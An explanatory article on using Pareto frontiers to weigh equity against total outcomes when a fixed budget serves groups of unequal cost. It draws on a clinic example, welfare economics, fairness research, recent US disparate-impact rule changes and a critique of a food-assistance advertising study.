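# Pareto frontiers for dividing a fixed budget between groups: equity against total outcomes

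## Budgets, groups and the Pareto frontier

A Pareto frontier is a curve that shows the best combinations of results a limited resource can achieve when more of one result means less of another. It is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), one of the founders of modern welfare economics. The curve can be used for a budget that serves two groups, one of which costs more per person to help. For example, a health service may pay more to reach patients in the mountains, and a city may pay more to advertise a benefit in a minority language. Because the budget is fixed, helping one more person in the costlier group means helping fewer people overall. The frontier shows the size of this loss, but people still have to decide how much of it to accept.

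### A clinic with 1,000 dollars

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 dollars for a course of treatment. Treating a patient in town costs 10 dollars, and treating one in a remote village costs 25 because a nurse has to drive there. Both places have more sick people than the clinic can afford to treat.

An allocation policy is a rule for handing out that resource, such as "treat whoever comes first" or "spend half in each place". It may involve chance, as in a lottery among the sick. The group outcome is the policy's result for one group, which here is the number of people in the group whom the clinic treats. The clinic can treat 100 people in town and nobody in the village if it spends everything in town, 40 in the village and nobody in town if it spends everything in the village, or 50 in town and 20 in the village if it splits the money evenly.

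Write *t* for town patients and *v* for village patients. The clinic can reach any pair that satisfies

10*t* + 25*v* ≤ 1,000

and all those pairs together make up the feasible set. On a graph with *t* along the bottom and *v* up the side, they fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 40).

Some points in the triangle are plainly bad. Suppose the clinic spends 200 dollars on leaflets that bring in nobody and splits the other 800 evenly, treating 40 people in town and 16 in the village. Without the leaflets, it could have treated 50 and 20. One allocation Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one, so (50, 20) dominates (40, 16). The allocation (60, 16) also dominates (40, 16), because the town gains and the village loses nothing.

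Take away every dominated point and what remains is the Pareto frontier. For the clinic it is the sloping edge of the triangle, the line from (100, 0) to (0, 40). (Strictly, the clinic cannot treat half a patient, so the frontier is a row of dots on or just under that line. With larger numbers the difference stops mattering.)

Along the frontier, treating one more village patient means treating two and a half fewer in town. The exchange rate is the number of units of one group's outcome that people give up for one more unit of the other's. Here it is the same everywhere, because the hundredth patient in town costs as much as the first. If ten of the villagers lived beside the main road and cost only 15 dollars each, the rate would be 1.5 for those ten and 2.5 after that, and the frontier would bend where the rate changed. An exchange rate therefore describes one point on the frontier, and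 applies to the whole frontier only in simple cases.

Dominance can narrow the clinic's options to the frontier, but it can't rank the points on it. Neither (100, 0) nor (50, 20) dominates the other, because the town does better under one and the village does better under the other. The same is true of any two distinct points on the frontier, since a dominated point would not be on it.

The test also applies to groups rather than individuals. In *Fair Policy Targeting* (Viviano and Bradic, 2020), for example, the planner prefers any allocation that raises one group's welfare without lowering the other's, and uses fairness only to choose among allocations that dominance leaves unranked. But both groups can gain while some of their members lose. When the clinic moves from (40, 16) to (50, 20), it may also change its rule about whom to see first, and someone among the original 40 may no longer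 be seen.

### Two meanings of efficiency

Writers on this subject use "efficiency" to mean two different things. One is total outcomes, the sum of results over all groups. Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023) use it this way in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, a study of advertisements for food assistance in California, where the "efficient" strategy is the one that brings in the most applications for the money. Economists more often mean Pareto efficiency. In the usual textbook definition, given in a McGraw Hill chapter on welfare economics, an allocation is efficient if no reallocation could make some people better off without making others worse off. According to the chapter, this definition is meant to keep efficiency and equity as separate as possible.

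For the clinic the two meanings come apart quickly:

| Town | Village | Spent on treatment | Total treated | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | $1,000 | 100 | Yes |
| 50 | 20 | $1,000 | 70 | Yes |
| 0 | 40 | $1,000 | 40 | Yes |
| 80 | 0 | $800 | 80 | No: (100, 0) dominates it |
| 40 | 16 | $800 | 56 | No: (50, 20) dominates it |

Only (100, 0) maximizes the total, but every point on the frontier is Pareto efficient. An allocation off the frontier can also have a higher total than one on it. A clinic that treats 80 people in town and leaves 200 dollars unspent has a higher total than one that treats 50 in town and 20 in the other group, but only the second is Pareto efficient.

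A "trade-off between equity and efficiency" therefore needs the first meaning, because moving along the frontier towards the village gives up no Pareto efficiency. *Equity, social justice and the 'efficient economy'* (2024) makes this objection forcefully, arguing that efficiency means avoiding waste and that it is "bizarre" to describe taking equity seriously as a waste. This seems right as a complaint about vocabulary, since the clinic that treats 50 and 20 wastes nothing. But whatever we call this, the clinic still treats 30 fewer people than it could have. Le Grand, in *Equity versus Efficiency*, is more cautious and argues that the conflict depends on how people interpret each term.

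The trade-off between equity and total outcomes also applies only on the frontier. Andersen and Maibom, economists quoted in niepelt.ch's *Efficiency versus Equity*, argue that a country with badly designed institutions is below its frontier and can improve both its economic performance and its income equality. The same can be true of city services. In *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, Liu and Garg (2024) studied how New York City inspects reports of damaged trees and found policies that were both more efficient and more equitable than the existing one. An agency that defends a gap between groups as necessary for good total outcomes should first show that it is on the frontier.

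### From utility to algorithms

The first curves of this kind plotted people's utility, the satisfaction they get from what they consume. Pareto had argued that nobody can add one person's utility to another's. If that is so, there is no total to maximise, and dominance is about the only test left. The economist Roy Harrod saw a problem with this test in 1938, as HET Website's *The Paretian System* recounts. Nearly every policy hurts someone, so an economist who applied the test strictly could not have recommended even the repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's old restrictions on grain imports.

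Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to fix the Pareto test in 1939. In Kaldor's version, a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers out of their gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* gives the standard reply. If the winners do compensate the losers, everyone gains and the original test was enough. If they don't, the losers are still worse off, even though they could have been compensated.

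Maurice Allais introduced the frontier in 1943, and Samuelson (1950), in *Evaluation of Real National Income*, drew it explicitly as the "utility possibility" frontier. Its slope gives one person's gain against another's loss, so it is an early version of the clinic's exchange rate. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had already warned that there are infinitely many Pareto-optimal allocations, and that the best one for society need not be the one a competitive market reaches. Samuelson and Abram Bergson accepted that picking the best one takes a value judgement. They wanted economists to write that judgement down as a function that ranks the points, so that others could inspect it.

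When the axes show counts of patients, such as 50 and 20, the counts can be added without comparing utilities. But using the sum to measure success assumes that a treatment in town is worth exactly as much as one in the village, which doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

The best-known image of this trade-off is the leaky bucket in Okun's *Equality and Efficiency* (1975). Okun asked readers to imagine a tax averaging 4,000 dollars on each family in the richest twentieth of the country, with the proceeds going to the poorest fifth. The poorest fifth has four times as many families, so each would receive 1,000 dollars if nothing were lost. But the money is carried in a leaky bucket. If a tenth leaks out, each poor family gets 900 dollars, and if 99 per cent leaks out, it gets 10. Okun asked readers how much leakage they would accept. Reed College's *Arthur Okun and the "Leaky Bucket"* lists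 the leaks he had in mind, including administrative costs and both rich and poor working less.

In these terms the clinic's bucket loses 60 per cent, because the clinic gives up two and a half treatments in town for each one it delivers in the village. The cause is different, since the loss comes from the village being further away and not from people working less or money disappearing. In both cases, though, the size of the leak depends on present methods. Having a nurse see twenty villagers on one trip, for example, would shrink the clinic's leak.

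Okun used both meanings of efficiency. In the definition quoted in The Incidental Economist's *More Okun*, society becomes more efficient when it produces more of some products "and no less of others", which is dominance applied to goods. His leaky bucket measures how much of a transferred sum is left.

Computer scientists came to the question through algorithmic fairness, the study of statistical models that now help to decide who gets a loan, a medical check or a visit from a social worker. Researchers first asked whether the models' predictions met rules of parity, such as making errors at the same rate in each racial group. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) argues that these rules leave out what the decisions do to people. Its example is a public defender's office that can pay for some clients' rides to court, where a client who misses a hearing may be arrested.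 In Santa Clara County, California, spending the money where each dollar prevents the most missed hearings favours people who live near the courthouse, and Vietnamese clients tend to live further out. With a budget of about 80,000 dollars, this plan would spend 7.40 dollars per white client and 5.38 per Vietnamese client.

They then drew a frontier for an invented population with two equal groups and enough rides for a third of the clients. Handing out the rides at random satisfies demographic parity, meaning that each group's share of recipients equals its share of the eligible population. But this allocation is dominated and falls below the frontier, because many rides go to people who would have come to court anyway. The office could get more people from both groups to court by keeping each group's number of rides the same and giving them to the members whom a ride helps most.

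Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, proved that a family of fairness rules based on cause and effect almost always leads to a dominated policy when places are limited. One of these rules says that a college must admit applicants who would graduate if admitted at the same rate in every racial group. Under such a rule, the college could almost always have had both more graduates and a more diverse class. The proof applies to people who care about those two results. Someone who values a fair procedure for its own sake can accept the proof and still keep the rule, knowing what the college gives up in graduates and diversity. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) takes that position seriously in the case of diabetes screening. It finds little reason to equalise error rates, but gives more weight to the worry that using race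 to predict the disease, although it makes the estimates more accurate, might encourage a belief in inherent differences between races.

Later work focuses more on limited budgets. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) points out that requiring parity across a whole range of predictions penalises gaps among people the agency could never have afforded to help, and it proposes measuring only the range where decisions are made. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) shows that the loss from enforcing some fairness rules has no upper limit. In the clinic example, the loss would be large if a village patient cost 990 dollars. Treating equal numbers would then mean one patient from each place, while spending the whole budget in the town would treat a hundred.

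Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, work out the frontier over every possible decision rule. For yes-or-no decisions based on a person's chance of success, such as the chance of repaying a loan, they find that the best rules set a separate cut-off for each group. With some measures of fairness, the rule selects people below a cut-off instead of above it, so it picks people with lower chances over people with higher ones. Their graph plots the decision-maker's own goal against a fairness score, while the clinic's graph has one axis for each group, so the two frontiers show different trade-offs.

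### The steps

Okun ended his book by asking for two things, which the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Today's big U.S. economic trade-off isn't equality or efficiency* quotes: better measurement of the leaks, and a more focused public discussion of how much people want equality. Koenecke and colleagues divide their work in the same way. They first estimate what each advertising plan would achieve and then ask people which result they prefer. In practice the two halves break down into smaller jobs:

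1. Choose the groups, the outcome to count and the measure of equity. The clinic counted treatments, which puts a cured rash on a level with a saved life.
2. Estimate what spending achieves for each group. The clinic knew its costs. Most agencies don't, and they also have to ask who would have done just as well without help.
3. Find the frontier, by optimisation, by simulation or, where the case allows it, by joining two extreme allocations with a straight line.
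4. Check whether any part of the resulting curve is worse for both groups than some other part.
5. Draw it, which means deciding what goes on the axes, where the curve stops and what stays fixed.
6. Choose a point, either by an ethical rule or by asking people.

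## Choosing the groups, the outcome and the measure of equity

The clinic's frontier depends on three choices. The groups are town and village, the outcome is the number of treatments, and the measure of equity compares the numbers treated in each group. Other choices would have produced a different curve from the same 1,000 dollars. They would also have changed the argument that followed, because the graph leaves out any loss that isn't counted.

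### Who counts as a group

Two groups are worth separating if they cost different amounts to reach or start from different positions. Both were true of Spanish speakers in California. Instructions for public benefits often default to English, and some families fear that claiming food assistance will cause trouble for relatives who are not citizens. Koenecke and colleagues worked with GetCalFresh, an online service that helps people apply for food assistance and pays for advertisements to reach them. In every county, Spanish speakers made up a smaller share of GetCalFresh applicants than of people below the poverty line.

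The researchers sorted applicants by the language they chose on the form, English or Spanish. This rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't identify bilingual people, who are counted only in the group they chose. It also leaves out speakers of other languages. GetCalFresh offers the form in Chinese, but few people use that version. The two-group frontier would look the same whether or not an advertising plan reached Chinese speakers.

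The group an agency counts can also differ from the group it can target. GetCalFresh targeted its Spanish advertisements at people who searched in Spanish and had set Google to Spanish. The researchers expected that spending the whole daily budget on these advertisements would produce 20 applications a day, 7 of them in English.

Merging groups can hide differences in what helps them. *Trade-offs Between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues, 2022) uses a model's predictions of how 3,375 homeless households in an American metropolitan area would fare with each of three services. By these predictions, transitional housing, which offers up to two years of accommodation with intensive support, was the best service for 68 per cent of households. But it was best for 85 per cent of those without children and only 16 per cent of those with children.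 It was also best for 95 per cent of Black men and 46 per cent of Black women, so treating Black households as one group would hide a large difference. If splitting a group in two reveals differences this large, the original group was too broad. However, smaller groups give noisier estimates, and a frontier for ten groups is hard to draw or discuss.

Sometimes the available records determine which groups can be compared. GetCalFresh doesn't ask about race because the application doesn't require it, so nobody can use its forms to compare racial groups.

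### What US law allows in 2026

The legal risk is much greater when an agency uses group membership to decide whom to help than when it uses it to measure results. The main federal rule is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. For nearly sixty years from 1966, Justice Department regulations under Title VI also covered disparate impact, meaning policies that unintentionally harm one group more than others.

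The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its regulations on 10 December 2025, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same on 11 June 2026. The Department of Agriculture (USDA), which runs the food-assistance programme, followed on 17 June, according to PolicyRisk's *USDA Ends Unintentional Discrimination Penalties Overnight*. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that the health department did so on 24 July, without first inviting public comment. A food-assistance office that reaches few Spanish speakers therefore no longer risks a USDA penalty under these regulations for that alone.

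Closing such a gap by using race or national origin is legally difficult. The Department of Justice cites the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious college admissions, under which any such use must pass strict scrutiny, meaning that it must serve a compelling public interest and be narrowly tailored to it. Courts have applied this test to farm aid. *USDA Finalizes Rule Eliminating Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Regulations* reports that federal judges blocked race-based criteria in a USDA loan-forgiveness programme in 2021 and an emergency relief programme in 2024.

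The law is less clear on language, which Title VI covers only through national origin. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about Alabama's English-only driving tests, the Supreme Court held that private citizens could not sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations. That left enforcement to federal agencies, and the four departments above have now given it up. An undated USDA non-discrimination statement counts limited English proficiency as part of national origin and adds that information "may be made available" in other languages. The February wording in USDA (2026) lists national origin but not English proficiency. The new wording doesn't change the statute, but it gives an applicant who needs Spanish less to cite. Advertising in Spanish still seems safer than a quota by ethnicity, since anybody can answer an advertisement.

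Agencies still have a reason to measure results by group. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* notes that in July 2025 the Attorney General advised recipients of federal money to evaluate the racial impact of "facially neutral" criteria. That advice is hard to reconcile with the department's decision to rescind its disparate impact rule five months later. Ignoring group membership can also do harm. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite risk scores that leave out gender and so overestimate women's risk of reoffending, which may put more women in jail.

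### What to count

An agency can count the resources people receive, the results they achieve or the need it relieves. Resources are the easiest to audit, but counting them gives full credit for a ride to court even if the client would have attended anyway. Results are closer to the purpose of most programmes, though counting them favours people who are easy to help. Counting need favours those who are worst off, including some for whom the help does little.

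An agency can also combine them. For rides to court, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest scoring each client as

(*a* + *c*₁*y*) × (1 + *c*₂*f*)

where *a* is 1 if the client gets a ride, *y* is 1 if the client appears in court, and *f* is 1 if the client often meets the police and so is more likely to be jailed over a missed hearing. Suppose *c*₁ is 4 and *c*₂ is 0.5. A client who gets a ride and appears then scores 5, one who appears unaided scores 4, and both scores rise by half for someone who often meets the police. Someone still has to pick the constants, but critics can see them and propose others.

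The food-assistance study counts conversions, which are submitted applications, rather than people who received benefits. If the county rejected Spanish applications more often than English ones, the extra advertising cost for Spanish speakers would be even larger per person receiving benefits than per application.

Anti-poverty programmes mostly select recipients by need. In 2020, 962 programmes gave cash transfers to 1.36 billion people, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). Many of these programmes use a proxy means test, which estimates a household's poverty from easily observed facts. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (2022), Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues asked whether the poorest households also gain the most.

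They used an experiment in 653 villages in western Kenya. GiveDirectly, a charity that Niehaus co-founded, gave about 1,000 dollars, three-quarters of an average household's annual spending, to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. Interviewers returned between 9 and 31 months after the scheduled start of payments. The researchers studied 4,749 eligible households, some of which had received the money. They used 16 facts recorded beforehand, such as household size and major assets, to predict how poor each household would be without the money and how much the money would help it. They then compared the half predicted to be poorest with the half predicted to gain most, and some households were in both halves.

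| Outcome | Poorest half, without the money | Highest-gain half, without the money | Extra gain from choosing the highest-gain half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per head | 31% below average | 25% above average | 51% of the average gain |
| Assets per head | 75% below average | 58% above average | 19% of the average gain |
| Income per head | 43% below average | 9% above average | 18% of the average gain |

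(The last column uses gains for whole households.)

The poorest half consumed 45 per cent less per head than the highest-gain half, but the money raised consumption by 64 per cent more in the highest-gain half than in the poorest half. Household size was by far the best predictor of both consumption without the money and the gain from it. Larger households were better off per head to begin with and gained more, perhaps because they could spare someone to try a riskier line of work.

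An index of food security gave the opposite result, with some evidence that poorer households gained more. But the index measures something close to food per person, and every household received the same sum, so large households would show smaller gains. When Haushofer and colleagues used each household's total food consumption instead, the trade-off reappeared. An agency that switched from households to people could therefore reverse its view of who benefits most without any new information about the families.

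This result comes from one programme in one place, and Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues cite a cash programme in Niger where other researchers found no such trade-off. The money also spread through the local economy, and the experiment was too small to tell whether some recipients spread more of it than others. In the published version (2025), they conclude that targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive here unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". Whether to target this way therefore depends on how much more a dollar should count when it goes to a poorer family, which the experiment can't determine. The working paper also suggests avoiding the choice by giving cash to those who can use it best and using other programmes to remove whatever holds the poorest back.

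A proxy for need can also misstate a group's need. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that picked patients for extra medical help by predicting their care costs. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those picked from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, a figure that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* repeats. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the finding comes from a single algorithm at one academic medical centre.

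Testing how well the algorithm predicted cost would not have exposed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional check would have missed it, because cost was measured well and the error was in using cost to stand for need. A more direct measure of illness can reveal this error when it is used to compare patients with the same score. If one group is sicker at every score, cost understates that group's need.

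### Five measures of equity

With the groups and the outcome fixed, "equal" can still mean several things:

- Equal shares of recipients, or demographic parity: a group with a fifth of the eligible people gets a fifth of the places.
- Equal spending per head: the agency spends the same average amount on the eligible members of each group.
- Equal gains: the programme improves the average outcome by the same amount in each group.
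- Equal final outcomes: the groups end up at the same level, wherever they started.
- Best result for the worst-off group: the agency raises the lowest group's outcome as far as it can, whatever gap remains.

The clinic example shows that the first two can differ widely. If the town and the village have the same number of sick people, equal spending treats 50 in the town and 20 in the village. Equal shares of recipients means treating 28 in each, with 20 dollars left over. Similarly, spending an equal sum per client on rides to court buys fewer rides for people who live far away.

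Equal shares can also waste help. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical diabetes programme with too few blood-sugar monitors. One group of patients improves quickly with a monitor, another improves slowly, and a third dislikes the technology but improves without it. Equal shares would give some of the monitors to the third group, leaving fewer for patients who need them.

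The same authors give a small example in which the measures disagree. Two groups share two units of budget. Without help, group A's outcome is 1 and group B's is 4. Each unit adds 2 to A's outcome or 4 to B's.

| Units to A and B | Final outcomes | Gains | Gap in outcomes | Gap in gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 1 and 12 | 0 and 8 | 11 | 8 | 13 |
| 1 and 1 | 3 and 8 | 2 and 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
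| 2 and 0 | 5 and 4 | 4 and 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The last two rows show that giving everything to A is fairer than an even split when measured by the gap in final outcomes, but less fair when measured by the gap in gains. None of the three allocations dominates another, so dominance can't be used to choose between them. People who think the programme is responsible for correcting the 3-point gap that existed before it began will look at final outcomes, while people who think it should treat both groups alike from now on will look at gains.

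The worst-off rule also gives everything to A, since that lifts the lowest outcome from 3 to 4. A known weakness of this rule is that it would still give A the whole budget if A hardly responded to help. This is one reason some ethical rules for ranking points also give weight to the total. Killian and colleagues compare groups by their average outcome per member, because a large group can have a high total while most of its members do badly.

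### Measures that cannot both hold

In the table a cleverer allocation might have satisfied everyone. Mashiat and colleagues proved that for some pairs of measures no allocation can, except in special cases. In their study of homeless services, each household has a predicted chance *u* of staying out of the system for two years with the service it receives. Its chance would be *u*ₘₐₓ with the best service for it and *u*ₘᵢₙ with the worst. They call *u* − *u*ₘᵢₙ the household's improvement and *u*ₘₐₓ − *u* its regret. Added together,

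(*u* − *u*ₘᵢₙ) + (*u*ₘₐₓ − *u*) = *u*ₘₐₓ − *u*ₘᵢₙ

and the right-hand side is the same whatever service the household gets. For households without children this spread averaged 7 percentage points, and for those with children it averaged 4. If both groups have the same average improvement, their average regrets must differ by 3 points. If they have the same regret, their improvements must differ by 3. An agency can equalise both only if the average spreads are equal.

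The conflict appeared in caseworkers' actual assignments. Households without children were 1.3 points ahead on improvement, so by that measure the system favoured them. But they were also 1.6 points further from their best service, so by regret it favoured households with children. The two gaps add up to 2.9, which matches the 3-point difference in spreads apart from rounding. These are small gaps between modelled predictions and don't prove that caseworkers favoured anyone, but they show that an auditor could reach either verdict from the same records by choosing the measure.

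The choice between measuring gains in points and in proportion can also change which group appears to benefit more. If a programme raises one group's success rate from 10 to 20 per cent and another's from 40 to 55, the second group gains more percentage points, but the first has the larger proportional gain. In a simplified model, Mashiat and colleagues showed that gains can be equal on both measures only if the groups have the same mix of starting levels or everybody receives the service that helps them least. Since the second case would satisfy both measures without helping anybody, an agency should check which allocation a measure ranks highest before adopting it.

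### The benchmark population

Measuring demographic parity requires a population to compare recipients with. For San Diego County, Koenecke and colleagues used people below the poverty line, of whom 23 per cent mainly speak Spanish at home. With Google's default settings, about 7 per cent of conversions came from Spanish speakers. Census figures on poverty are easy to get, but the poverty line only approximates the eligibility rules for food assistance. All residents would be a worse benchmark, since most aren't eligible.

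A better reference population might be eligible people who haven't enrolled yet, because they are the ones advertising can help. This could change the target substantially. Suppose 230 of every 1,000 eligible people speak Spanish, and half of them already receive benefits, compared with 70 per cent of the other 770. Spanish speakers would then make up 115 of the 346 people not yet enrolled, which would raise the target from 23 to 33 per cent.

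The two percentages in the study are also based on different definitions of the groups. The 23 per cent refers to the language people speak at home, and the 7 per cent to the language they chose on the form. If a fifth of those who speak Spanish at home filled in the English form, proportional outreach would result in 18.4 per cent of forms being in Spanish, and an agency aiming for 23 per cent of forms would overshoot.

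The cost of such an error can be worked out from the study's estimates. Spending the whole daily budget on English advertisements brings in 36 English and 3 Spanish applications, and spending it all on Spanish ones brings in 7 and 13. If a divided budget gives a weighted average of the two, as the researchers assume, the three targets give:

| Target share of Spanish applications | English applications a day | Spanish applications a day | Total |
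|---|---|---|---|
| 18.4% | 27.0 | 6.1 | 33.1 |
| 23% | 24.0 | 7.2 | 31.1 |
| 33% | 18.4 | 9.1 | 27.5 |

The frontier is the same in every row, and only the point labelled "parity" moves along it. GetCalFresh later shifted its spending to roughly the 23 per cent mark, and the researchers gave the same figure to the people they surveyed. That shift seems to be in the right direction, because about 70 per cent of those who speak Spanish at home would have to use the English form before 7 per cent could count as parity. The right size for the shift is much less certain, so an agency could mark all three targets on its graph.

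## Measuring what each group gains from spending

One end point of the food-assistance frontier is 36 English and 3 Spanish applications a day, and the other is 7 English and 13 Spanish. Both come from about two weeks of advertising in San Diego County in 2020. The researchers calculated every other point as a weighted average of the two, so an error in any of the four numbers affects every point between the end points.

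### Two campaigns that took turns

Google auctions the advertising space next to its search results, and advertisers bid on the words people type. Koenecke and colleagues listed the English searches that had most often led to applications, such as "apply for food stamps", and translated them into Spanish. They ran one campaign for each list.

Some search terms, such as "SNAP", the federal programme's initials, are the same in English and Spanish, so GetCalFresh could have bid against itself and raised its own costs if both campaigns had run at once. The researchers therefore divided the day into six four-hour blocks and gave each campaign every other block. The campaigns swapped blocks every day, and the researchers randomly chose which one started each week. The English campaign had a budget of 385 dollars a day and the Spanish one had 115.

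The researchers did this twice, with different bidding methods. From 28 September to 12 October they used "Maximize Conversions", in which Google tries to get as many applications as the budget allows. From 13 to 25 October they used "Target CPA", in which the advertiser sets a target cost per application, here 2.97 dollars, and Google tries to keep the average near it. An application from the Spanish campaign cost 3.8 times as much as one from the English campaign under Maximize Conversions, and 1.4 times as much under Target CPA.

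The extra cost of reaching Spanish speakers therefore seems to depend heavily on a setting in Google's software. The researchers suspect that Spanish conversions cost more because fewer people search in Spanish, but they could not see inside the auction to check. The comparison between the two methods is also imprecise, because they ran in different weeks and the researchers scaled the first method's counts by the budget and the second's by the money actually spent. For example, a campaign that has a budget of 115 dollars, spends only 60 and brings in 4 applications would get 14 applications per 400 dollars of budget, but 27 per 400 dollars spent.

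The main curve uses the results from Maximize Conversions, although Koenecke and colleagues describe Target CPA as the less expensive method. If Target CPA could also have brought in more applications from both groups for $400, the curve would be the frontier only for Maximize Conversions, and GetCalFresh's real frontier would lie above it.

### Six to one, or three to one?

Moving the whole budget from English to Spanish advertisements loses 29 English-speaking applicants and gains 10 Spanish-speaking ones. The exchange rate is

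(36 − 7) / (13 − 3) = 2.9

or about three to one. Koenecke and colleagues label this setting six to one, and they don't explain the difference. The cost ratio of 3.8 doesn't give six, and neither do the end points when converted into prices. At 400 dollars a day, the Spanish campaign pays about 31 dollars for each Spanish-speaking applicant, and the same money would bring in 2.8 English speakers through the English campaign. Six to one could not hold along the whole line either, because 10 more Spanish speakers would then cost 60 English speakers, and the English campaign only brings in 36. The Target CPA setting has a similar mismatch, with a cost ratio of 1.4 and a label of three to one.

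The label matters because the researchers used it in a survey question that offered a choice between one Spanish-speaking applicant and six English-speaking ones. Someone willing to give up four English speakers for one Spanish speaker would refuse to give up six, but would accept the trade that the end points describe.

### Scaling up a small campaign

GetCalFresh normally spends about 400 dollars a day on these advertisements in San Diego. The English campaign had nearly that much, but the Spanish campaign had 115 dollars. The all-Spanish end point therefore appears to be the Spanish campaign's result multiplied by about three and a half, though Koenecke and colleagues say only that they normalised the counts by budget.

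Multiplying in this way assumes that the last dollar brings in as many people as the first. But a search advertisement can only reach people who are searching. If 115 dollars already reached most of the people searching in Spanish, a larger budget would mainly pay more to reach the same people. Suppose the full budget brought in 10 Spanish speakers instead of 13, and still 7 English speakers. The exchange rate would then be 4.1 instead of 2.9.

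The end points also vary by chance. Koenecke and colleagues give 95 per cent intervals for their survey results but none for the advertising results. A rough interval is possible if both campaigns spent their full budgets and the counts rise in proportion to spending. On those assumptions, 13 Spanish applications a day at 400 dollars corresponds to about 56 over the 15 days of the experiment. A random count of 56 typically varies by up to 15 either way, so the daily figure could be about 10 to 16. The same calculation for all four numbers gives an exchange rate between 2.1 and 4.6. This range excludes six, but it is probably too narrow because it ignores differences between days and any error from the scaling.

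Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller campaign. If the researchers had split the same 500 dollars a day evenly, this calculation would have given a range of 2.2 to 4.0, and they would have had to scale up the Spanish result much less.

### People who would have applied anyway

Some of the people who click on an advertisement and then apply would have applied without it, perhaps through the county's website. The treatment effect is only the difference the advertisement made. If *Y*(1) is 1 when a person would apply after seeing the advertisement and 0 otherwise, and *Y*(0) is the same measure for that person without the advertisement, then the effect on that person is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). Nobody can observe both, so researchers usually compare two randomly chosen groups, one that sees the advertisement and one that doesn't.

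Rogers (2024), in *Retargeting Social Media Outreach for SNAP Take-up*, measured how GetCalFresh's advertising on Facebook and Instagram affected SNAP enrollment. The trial covered 16,510 people in Los Angeles who had nearly finished an application and then stopped. Between November 2021 and February 2022, Rogers aimed advertisements at 11,810 of them, chosen at random, and kept the rest as a control group. Rogers then used county records to see who had enrolled.

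Rogers found no detectable increase in enrolment from the campaign, even though it did well by the usual measures. About two-thirds of the targeted people saw an advertisement at least once, and each version drew more than 10,000 clicks. Among people who weren't already enrolled, the estimated effect was slightly below zero, and the top of the 95 per cent interval was 0.36 percentage points. Even at that upper limit, each extra enrolment would have cost 42 dollars, compared with 20 dollars in an earlier trial of letters to older people.

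Enrolment in the control group rose by 0.6 percentage points without any advertising. If the same share of the targeted people enrolled on their own, that would be about 71 people. An agency without a control group could have credited all of them to the 1,800-dollar campaign and reported a cost of 25 dollars each.

Counting conversions can also make the wrong audience look cheaper. In GetCalFresh's earlier Facebook campaigns, an application cost $1.27 among people who had nearly finished the form and $1.76 among people whom Facebook judged similar to past users. Those who had nearly finished may have been the most likely to apply anyway.

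The result may not carry over to San Diego, since people who use Google may never have heard of GetCalFresh, while everyone in Rogers's trial had already used it. Rogers also planned the trial as a pilot, and Facebook had just stopped GetCalFresh from directing its advertisements at the people most likely to apply. On the other hand, someone who types "apply for food stamps" is already trying to apply and might have succeeded without help. The San Diego experiment can't show how many would have, because one campaign or the other was running at every hour of the day. A few blocks with no advertisements would have helped to estimate that number.

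The answer could change the frontier a great deal. The table below counts only the additional applications, assuming that a fixed share of each language group would have applied anyway, whichever campaign reached them.

| Would have applied anyway | All-English budget (English, Spanish) | All-Spanish budget (English, Spanish) | English given up per Spanish gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36 and 3 | 7 and 13 | 2.9 |
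| Half of both groups | 18 and 1.5 | 3.5 and 6.5 | 2.9 |
| 20% of English, 50% of Spanish speakers | 28.8 and 1.5 | 5.6 and 6.5 | 4.6 |
| 70% of English, 10% of Spanish speakers | 10.8 and 2.7 | 2.1 and 11.7 | 0.97 |

If the shares are equal, the programme does less good than it appears to, but the exchange rate stays the same. If they differ, the exchange rate changes too. In the last row, the all-Spanish budget produces slightly more additional applications in total, 13.8 against 13.5, so equity and total outcomes no longer conflict. The shares are invented, and no one has measured the real ones. But English speakers could plausibly find it easier than Spanish speakers to apply in other ways, since instructions often default to English. If so, the published curve overstates how many total applications are lost by reaching Spanish speakers.

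To measure what each group gains, a trial needs enough people in each group. Rogers had separate Spanish-language groups, but each had only 1,145 people. In the second month, their enrolment fell by 1.5 percentage points relative to the Spanish control group, but this effect wasn't statistically different from the overall one. The group that costs more to reach is often smaller, so its gains are harder to measure.

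Agencies without trial data sometimes assume the size of the effect. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues assume that everyone who gets a ride to court attends, which makes the effect equal to the person's chance of missing court without one. But a ride doesn't solve every problem that keeps people away, such as illness or childcare, so if these problems are more common in one group, the assumption overstates that group's gain.

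### Outcomes nobody recorded

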